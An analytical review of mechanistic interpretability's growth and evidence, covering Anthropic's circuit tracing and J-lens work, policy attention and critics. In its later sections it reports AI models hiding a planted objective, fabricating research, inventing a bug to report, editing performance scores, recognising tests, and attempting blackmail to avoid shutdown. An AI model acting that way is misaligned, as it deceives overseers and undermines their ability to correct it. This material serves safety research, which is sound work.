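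The demonstration also left unexplained the steps by which Claude turns an active feature into a sentence. The intervention spoiled most of the model's answers, and Anthropic warned users not to expect reasonable ones, although it called the intervention "precise, surgical". An engineer who wanted to stop a model from writing dangerous code would need to change that behaviour without affecting the rest.

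Anthropic said it could use the same technique on features related to deception, crime and dangerous code, and that it believed further research could make models safer this way. The effect of changing those features is harder to judge than whether an answer is about a bridge, because a model that stops talking about deception may still deceive people. Steering with sparse autoencoders also performed poorly in the 2025 AxBench comparison, which was another reason for caution.

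### Amodei's race against his own product

In April 2025 Dario Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which made the case for the field to companies and governments. He argued that nobody could stop AI from advancing but that people could influence the order of developments. He wanted researchers to understand models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful.

Most of Amodei's reasons for interpretability research concerned what developers can't learn from a model's behaviour. A deceptive model would behave well during tests, so he compared testing for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Developers also find jailbreaks only by trying them, but someone who could see what dangerous knowledge a model contained might be able to block them systematically. The opacity of AI models is also a legal barrier to some uses, such as mortgage assessments, where lenders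 must be able to explain their decisions. Amodei added that interpretability could help biologists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences.

He was fairly sympathetic to people who doubted that AI would turn against its developers, because he thought the case for that danger still rested on vague theoretical arguments, without solid evidence from realistic situations. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun", because researchers might catch a model planning something harmful. This is a good argument for funding the field even if one thinks the danger is small, provided the methods are reliable enough that finding no such planning would be evidence of safety.

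Amodei's long-term aim was a "brain scan" for AI models, which he compared to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A developer would scan a model for signs of lying, power-seeking and other faults, retrain it, and scan it again. But he wanted developers to avoid training the model to pass the scan, just as machine learning researchers keep some examples out of training to use as an independent test. If training rewarded a model for looking harmless inside, the scan would no longer be independent evidence. Even without such training, repeated scanning makes the test somewhat less independent, because each decision based on a scan passes a little information about the test into training. Paul Christiano had raised a similar worry in 2021.

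### What the 2027 goal promised

In the essay, Amodei was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). But he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

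The goal is somewhat weaker than the full MRI, because it covers only "most" problems and doesn't specify very advanced models. Its target date is still three years before the start of the range Amodei would bet on. He did not say what counts as a problem, how often a method must find one to count as reliable, or who would judge. Nobody can calculate what share of a model's problems a method detects without knowing about the problems it missed.

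One way around this is to plant flaws deliberately. Anthropic had already tried this in an auditing game, in which multiple teams found the planted flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. With enough planted flaws, researchers could calculate a detection rate, though flaws that arise in training on their own may be harder to find.

Amodei's optimism was based on recent work at his own company. Its researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. They had also begun to trace circuits made of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one model activated a feature for Texas and then, together with "capital", one for Austin. Researchers had found only a small number of such circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions. He didn't discuss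 the results that had led Google DeepMind's team to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders the month before.

### Requests to companies and governments

Amodei encouraged other AI companies to put more resources into interpretability. He also encouraged academics and neuroscientists to take it up, since much of the work needs little computing power, and advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team.

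Dario Amodei didn't want governments to require interpretability tests of AI models yet, because it was unclear what companies would have to do to comply. He proposed requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supported controls on exports of advanced chips to China. If these gave democracies a lead of one or two years, those countries could use part of that time to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems.

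Anthropic stood to gain from much of this. Disclosure rules would be a relatively small burden, as it already published a safety policy of the kind Amodei wanted, and export controls would hold back Chinese competitors. The company was also investing in interpretability start-ups, including Goodfire that year. Tom McGrath, who worked at Goodfire, was one of the people Amodei thanked for comments on a draft.

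Amodei said openly that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability, especially to industries that pay a premium for explanations, and he told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. A company interested only in its own advantage would be unlikely to have urged its rivals to copy it. The essay is best read as sincere, but Amodei would profit if people believed it, so its technical claims need independent support.

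In a footnote, he complained of "cultural resistance" in universities. He said he had heard, but could not vouch for, a report that ICML had rejected a very popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on grounds that looked like a pretext. Competition may be enough to explain the rejection. In 2026, ICML accepted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability but rejected more than four in five workshop proposals overall.

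### The White House recommends a programme

Three months after Amodei's essay, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. One of the 15 headings in its first part is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The reasoning was military, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University research centre CSET. The administration saw unpredictable AI systems as hard to use in high-stakes national security work.

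Under that heading, the administration made three recommendations:

- DARPA should lead a programme to "advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Its partners would be NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems.
- The government should give these subjects priority in its next strategic plan for AI research.
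- Agencies and universities should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and security, among other things.

The plan specified no funding amount for any of the three. Breaking Defense, a military news site, noted that the plan was not an executive order and only recommended actions, but singled out the DARPA programme as particularly interesting.

Opinions differed on how much the plan offered. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, had wanted more specific measures, with the government favouring interpretable AI when it buys systems for high-stakes uses and signing research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. On 28 July the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, listed interpretability among the areas the plan overlooked, although the plan has a heading on it. AEI's *America's AI Action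 Plan* (2025) supported the point by quoting the opening of an Anthropic blog post about AI models as black boxes. Anthropic had written the post in May 2024 to announce its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, and AEI was still using it in a policy argument 14 months later.

The timing alone does not show that Amodei prompted the recommendation. He had asked governments for disclosure rules and export controls rather than a research programme, and he was mainly worried about models that deceive their developers. The Federation had also been pressing for action, and DARPA had funded work on explainable AI before.

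### From the recommendation to AI Forge

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and on 1 June it launched the AI Forge programme with NSF and CAISI. In its guide for university researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) quoted the Action Plan's sentence about interpretability as the source of its priorities.

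The guide sets out 15 research challenges, five of them on interpretability. DARPA uses the word much more broadly than the circuits researchers did:

| Challenge | What DARPA wants | Does it involve a model's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how they behave under stress | Yes |
| Long-horizon failures | Trace a failure back through a long series of interactions | No, researchers must work without access to them |
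| Automated interpretability | Produce explanations for different users and keep checking that they are true | Partly |
| AI agents | Explain why a system planned and took a series of actions | Partly |
| Scientific discovery | Judge research by AI systems that know more than human experts | Mostly not |

The first challenge is close to the field's aims. DARPA complained that many methods show only that a feature mattered, and it wanted claims that an experiment could test. In the third challenge, DARPA warned that automated explanations could be fluent but unfaithful and lead people to trust a system too much. A similar problem had already come up in scoring sparse autoencoder features.

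DARPA justified AI Forge partly by arguing that companies neglect such challenges because they bring no immediate profit. That may be true of tracing failures in military systems, but the argument is weaker for interpretability, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already funding and which Amodei hoped to sell.

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, described projects of up to a year, worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. DARPA expected to fund several a year but published no total. The first round had a limit of $1.5 million per project, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. That limit is higher than Open Philanthropy's largest grant to a university interpretability group, which covered two years.

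Interpretability might receive little of this. Each university could submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge, so a university that chose robustness could not also apply for interpretability. The programme promised researchers cloud access to large models and computing power. Applicants had to estimate the "compute or model credits" they needed, but credits to use a company's model don't necessarily let a researcher see its activations.

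Universities were keen, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shared the call with alignment researchers. By late August 2026, the first round had closed and the programme's website listed 129 institutions but still no active projects.

### A place on a magazine's list

On 12 January 2026, MIT Technology Review named mechanistic interpretability one of its ten breakthrough technologies of the year. The magazine had published such a list for 25 years, choosing the technologies it expected to have the greatest impact. Its readers include many engineers, investors and officials who do not read technical papers on interpretability.

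The list is an editorial forecast rather than a scientific prize. Editors can reasonably include a technology because it might become important, so interpretability's inclusion doesn't show that its methods already worked. On the cover of the issue, MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), the editors advertised a different story, about whether nuclear power could supply the electricity that AI data centres need.

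The announcement came a month after Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained why it had turned away from the field's more ambitious aims. The magazine's coverage gave no indication that one of the field's largest teams had lowered its expectations.

AI Forge is the later event most comparable in reach. It involved more institutions than any academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, although many of those institutions may have been more interested in control or robustness than in interpretability.

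### Did attention make the field grow?

If publicity had caused the field's growth, new teams, grants and workshops should mostly have followed it. The dates don't fit this well.

| Moment of attention | Already under way | Came in the same year or later |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude, May 2024 | Teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, university grants since 2022, training programmes | First ICML workshop, Goodfire's first venture capital |
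| Amodei's essay, April 2025 | Open Philanthropy's second large call, annual meetings in New England | NeurIPS workshop with more than 600 people |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | NSF's award for shared computing at Northeastern | AI Forge |
| MIT Technology Review's list, January 2026 | The NeurIPS workshop the month before | ICML workshop, nearly 300 people at the New England meeting |

Some entries in the last column had also begun before the publicity. ICML held its first workshop on the subject two months after Golden Gate Claude, but conferences choose workshops well in advance. NSF announced its award to Northeastern in the same month as Golden Gate Claude, after a review that must have started earlier. Open Philanthropy made its first large offer to circuits researchers in October 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

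*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper from many organisations, came out three months before Amodei's essay. In the essay, Amodei called for more work in a field that he described as already including company teams, start-ups, nonprofits and academics.

The field's growth also generated some of the public attention. Anthropic could release a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because it had a team large enough to extract millions of features from a commercial model. Google's DeepDream pictures had spread widely in 2015, when very few people worked on interpretability, but no comparable growth in the field followed for years. Public interest may not produce new researchers without grants, jobs and courses.

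Attention could still have sped up growth that had already begun. Venture investors are the most likely to have been influenced, because they need to believe that customers will want a product, and a working demonstration is easier to understand than a reconstruction error. Students may also have chosen the field after reading about it. Measuring this would require comparing applications to programmes such as MATS, or to the laboratories' interpretability teams, in the months before and after each event, while allowing for the general rise in applications to AI research.

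AI Forge is the only new source of funding documented as a result of political attention, because DARPA cited the Action Plan as its reason for it. AI Forge had no active projects by late August 2026, so its funding cannot explain the field's growth up to then.

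## Did the field grow faster than its results?

Supporters of mechanistic interpretability have made claims of very different strength. The most modest is that researchers can explain real computations inside language models. A stronger claim is that interpretability already improves safety work, and the strongest is that it will let developers verify that a model is not deceiving them.

### From Dallas to Austin

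In March 2025 Anthropic's team published a method for following a computation from feature to feature through a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. They gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The researchers took five steps to find out:

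1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks with 30 million features in place of neurons.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active. Where the imitation differed from the real model, they added an "error node" to make up the difference. They copied the attention patterns from the real model.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and drew the result as an "attribution graph".
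4. They removed the minor parts of the graph and grouped related features by hand.
5. They tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the real model.

The third step is manageable because features contribute to each other by simple addition once the attention patterns are fixed. If feature s has activation a_s and a connection of weight w_st to feature t, then t receives

Σ_s a_s · w_st + (contributions from error nodes) + (a constant).

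Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a feature for saying "Austin", while a "capital" feature has activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 to the same feature. Each contribution is the activation times the weight, so the "Texas" feature contributes 1.2, twice the "capital" feature's 0.6.

In the real graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

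The researchers also found that Claude sometimes plans its rhymes. In about half of the poems they examined, features for a possible rhyming word became active before Claude began the line.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged success by their own impression and drew their published examples from that quarter. Even in those examples, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

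Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so some of the computation stays hidden in every graph. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why a model attends to one word instead of another. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for help with a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude can't compute that cosine directly, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed the backward steps but not why Claude paid attention to the user's suggestion.

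Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a group of features, they held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer automatically agreed with the graph. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answers, such as the switch to Sacramento.

In a companion paper, Anthropic tested the method on a smaller, 18-layer model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) then announced a free version for open models, so outsiders could try it. One commenter on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the blog post about the research, wanted to see the method tested where its results could be checked externally, such as in a hard auditing game.

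### Words that Claude doesn't write

Sixteen months later, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which presented a method that needs no dictionary of features. The method looks for the words that a model is ready to output at each point in its processing, whether or not it goes on to output them.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from the residual stream at some layer, h_ℓ. A small change there alters the model's final layer, and a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian describes by how much. This matrix is different for every text, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 passages, including the effects on later words:

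J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list. An older method, the logit lens, applies the last step without J_ℓ and often gives nonsense in earlier layers.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the activations, and when the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

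Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "spider" simply contained a trace of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

They use the name J-space for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in any layer, but some tasks depend on it heavily. In one experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

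The lens often fails. In a broader test, the researchers applied the same swaps to 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and only 76 of 192 trials gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Questions about numbers did worst, either because the model handles numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong directions for them. The researchers also could not make sense of some of the lists.

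Outsiders have begun to check this work. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments that Anthropic invited from several experts. One of them, Neel Nanda, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Three researchers at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research and a co-author warned that the lens depends on the model's vocabulary, which may have separate entries for "Dog" and "chien" and none for "sheepdog". Hugging Face's *J-Space* presents a small worked example on an open model.

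Researchers can explain some computations in large models, and some of the evidence no longer depends on Anthropic. But they can't yet predict which computations a method will work on, and the figures for Claude still come only from Anthropic.

### A model with a planted objective

The best-known test of whether interpretability helps with safety is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on made-up documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases, including ones it had never practised exploiting, and to conceal that it was doing so.

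Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it didn't find the objective.

Access clearly helped, but the game doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the documents that taught the model its objective. A cleaner comparison would give every team the training data but only some teams the activations.

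Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in the same model. One feature represented the supposed biases and was active in all 100 short prompts written in a chat format, but in only one when they removed the format. The model had apparently made the biases part of its role as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in the J-lens lists even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective, or when they used the logit lens on the trained model.

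Both groups knew the objective before they looked. The two words appeared among ordinary ones such as "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", so an auditor who didn't know what was wrong might have overlooked them.

### Interpretability in tests before release

Anthropic has also used these methods on models it sells. It publishes a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major release. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which an auditing program invited the model to search for anything it was curious about. Claude chose recent interpretability research. The program returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Claude ignored these results and instead reported interpretability advances it had made up.

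The answer alone didn't show whether Claude had overlooked the results or distrusted them. The J-lens lists included "fake", "fraud" and "injection", the last a reference to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions or false information in material a model reads. Claude had evidently recognised a trick. The lens helped explain the strange response, but inventing the advances was still dishonest.

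Gurnee and colleagues also examined transcripts from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, Claude failed to find a software bug, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the list as Claude changed course, and "fake" appeared before Claude wrote any similar word. In another, Claude edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system. The transcripts already showed these actions, so the lens provided evidence about intent but did not uncover the misconduct.

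Its most useful result concerns tests that a model recognises as tests. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never tried to blackmail him in 180 runs, but it often remarked that the situation looked like a test. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The original result had therefore made the model look somewhat safer than it was, though in most of the other runs it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

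Gurnee and colleagues also tried to improve Haiku 4.5's behaviour. They interrupted it mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to respond with ethical principles. When it later worked uninterrupted, it was more honest about bugs it appeared to have fabricated. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for words related to ethics and reflection undid most of the improvement.

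| Model | What researchers suppressed | Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the planted objective | Features for reward-model biases | Adds a rhyme about its own poem | 48% | 12% |
| Model with the planted objective | Features for reward-model biases | Adds advice to call 911 to a list of law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Words that mark a scenario as a test | States that it is in a test | 71% | 3% |
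| Sonnet 4.5 | Words that mark a scenario as a test | Attempts blackmail | 0% | 7% |
| Haiku 4.5 after reflection training | Words about ethics and reflection | Dishonesty score | 0.07 | 0.22 |

All of these figures come from Anthropic's studies of its own models. They show that researchers can change safety-relevant behaviour by altering a model's internals, but they don't show that Anthropic withheld or fixed a model because of what it found there.

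Probes have moved further into everyday use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their research had informed probes used to detect misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. They also found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy knew of no case in which probes were useful for realistic oversight, so this is progress, though the evidence again comes from the company itself. Some of the credit also belongs to probing as a method, which is older than the field.

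### Could a scan show that a model is honest?

A developer who wants assurance needs to know how often a method would miss deception, and examples of detected deception don't establish that rate. Gurnee and colleagues wrote that they did "not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring the J-space was sufficient.

One reason is that models do a lot outside the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, this includes speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. In one experiment, Claude broke lines of text at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the J-lens lists. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked Claude how long a line was. If training made a deceptive habit as routine as breaking lines, the habit might not appear in the lists either.

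In one harmless example, the model with the planted objective answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient in a soup. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer, and that training had also built stronger, direct paths from recipes to chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but an auditor who traced only the hidden goal would have missed most of what produced the original answer.

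The lens also works poorly on ideas that have no single-token name, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. Better tools may reduce these limitations.

Nanda told Wiblin in 2025 that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. The forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give "robust guarantees". Later evidence gives little reason to disagree.

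### What the critics assume

Several critics had reached this conclusion earlier and thought the field should therefore shrink. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie examined the ways interpretability might reduce the dangers of AI. He told readers he had leaned towards overstatement to start a discussion.

In his argument about deception, he assumed that interpretability is worth a large investment only if it can do something other methods can't, such as exposing a model that behaves well in order to deceive. He then argued that deception could arise from harmless parts of a model working together, or from the model's interaction with the world, so even a complete list of features might not reveal it. Because existing methods were far from providing even that list, he thought most additional researchers would do more good elsewhere.

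The weakest premise is that only near-complete understanding would help. Paul Christiano had already argued in 2021 that partial understanding could be enough to raise an alarm. The blackmail experiment supports him, since the researchers learned something important by removing a few dozen words. But Segerie's point about interactions is still a strong objection to treating a clean scan as proof of safety.

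Stephen Casper made a more practical complaint in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). He thought researchers should judge an interpretability tool by whether engineers can use it to solve real problems, and should compare it with the alternatives. Instead, they often tested their methods on toy models and chose examples that worked. By his standard, years of papers had produced very few useful tools.

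Much of the field has since accepted Casper's standard, including the DeepMind researchers who found that sparse autoencoders lost to simple probes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes his conclusion with examples of improvements that came from interpretability. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of examining an image classifier to build a better one, and the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design new kinds of language model. These uses are real, but most made AI more capable rather than safer, so they do little to reassure people who fund the field for safety.

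Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, questioned the whole strategy of working upwards from small parts. Their argument has four steps:

1. Large AI models are complex systems, and people can't usually reduce the behaviour of such systems to a mechanism simple enough to grasp.
2. Mechanistic interpretability assumes that they can.
3. Its record fits the first premise, because one promising method after another has disappointed.
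4. Researchers should therefore start with a model's high-level representations and behaviour and work down only as far as they need to.

The third step depends partly on which version of the essay one reads. The newsletter version says that Google DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability. The AI Frontiers website version says, more accurately, that DeepMind's researchers were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. It also says that the field "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior", which is hard to reconcile with the Dallas and rhyming experiments from two months earlier. Hendrycks also had an interest in the outcome, because he had co-written the main paper on representation engineering, a top-down alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

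The first step is harder to answer. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues a stronger version of it, that the best way to predict a complex agent in its environment may be to run it there, because no shortcut exists. However, the essay allows that a coarser model of the system might predict it reliably. The J-lens is arguably such a model. It ignores over nine-tenths of the variation in Claude's activations and still predicts the effect of many changes. Its success is encouraging for interpretability but also lends some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because the lens starts with whole words rather than neurons or circuits.

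### Useful now or understood completely?

Nanda responded to these doubts by changing what his team at Google DeepMind counted as success. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose problems that matter directly for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They should then find a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the problem that they can study on today's models.

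Teams in the programme are expected to start with the simplest methods: prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe or steering its activations. They invent something more complex only if these fail. Researchers may also explore a promising subject out of curiosity for a fixed period, but they should then use a proxy task to check whether they have learned anything real.

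*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff were working on pragmatic interpretability. If the field has hundreds of researchers, most of them are working on something else.

The main danger of the programme is that a team may do well on the proxy without solving the problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the approach "quietly broken" and objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. For example, a team that wants a model to stop treating safety tests as tests might measure how often the model mentions being tested. The team could reduce the mentions to zero while the model still recognised every test. To detect this, the team would need some of the deeper understanding that the programme treats as optional.

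Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, defended the older aim of fully understanding how neural networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. This helps most when a model's behaviour isn't enough to tell, as when the model is deceptive.

Gao also thought the ambitious programme was making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. His team had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to few others and the circuits for simple tasks are small enough for people to follow. Anthropic had also hoped early on to build models that are easy to read, and the newer approach has a similar drawback. Companies would have to give up some performance to train their main models this way, and the method does not directly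 explain the models they already have.

Gao's argument is strongest for problems that no proxy task captures, and Nanda's for problems that developers face today. The J-lens partly fits both arguments. Once researchers have computed its matrices, reading a layer takes one multiplication, so it is the kind of simple tool Nanda recommends. But Gurnee and colleagues developed it while studying how models reason, without a particular product or safety test in mind.

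### Fifteen months before the end of 2027

Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. By October 2026 the company had much better tools than when he set that goal. Circuit tracing requires a large trained dictionary and hours of human interpretation, while the J-lens produces a list of words that anyone can read and takes little enough compute to apply to many transcripts.

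None of the studies described here gives a detection rate across many kinds of problem, so they don't establish how reliable the methods are. The auditing game used one model, and in the later experiments on models with planted faults, the researchers knew what they were looking for. The researchers call the J-lens "a useful addition to the auditing toolkit", which is much more modest than Amodei's goal.

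Anthropic could plant faults in dozens of models and have independent teams search for them. It would also need models without faults, to count false alarms, and teams without access to the activations, to measure what interpretability added. Anthropic could run this test before the end of 2027. Teams using interpretability could pass it, but the published evidence does not make a pass likely.

### What would count as falling behind?

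The number of researchers grew from a handful to hundreds in about five years. Understanding can't be counted in the same way, and a count of papers would mostly reflect the number of researchers. Whether the results fell behind therefore depends on what one compares them with.

Researchers now study some models much sooner after their release. The Circuits thread analysed an image classifier that was about five years old. Lindsey and colleagues studied a commercial language model five months after its release, and Gurnee and colleagues included Opus 4.6 after a similar interval. But newer models contain far more to explain, and nobody knows whether the share that researchers understand is rising or falling.

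The field is well behind its early promises. Olah's long-term aim in 2021 was to understand one modern network completely, and researchers have not come close. Olah never said it would be quick, but it is fair to judge the field by that aim because many people joined or funded it hoping for something like this.

Some defenders of the field reject any demand that it be useful early. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. Governments do fund basic science without requiring early usefulness, and by that standard a decade is a short time. The induction head, which began as a curiosity in a two-layer model, is a small example of a finding with uses its discoverers had not planned.

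However, Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded. A fair sample would include the research programmes that looked equally deep and failed, and the argument gives no way to tell whether interpretability is one of them. The argument is also weaker for safety funding. A funder who wants to know how neural networks think can wait decades for an answer, but one who fears that deceptive AI could arrive within a few years has to compare interpretability with what the same researchers could do in that time on control, better tests or security. Redwood Research made this comparison in 2023 and left the field, while Anthropic made it and kept hiring.
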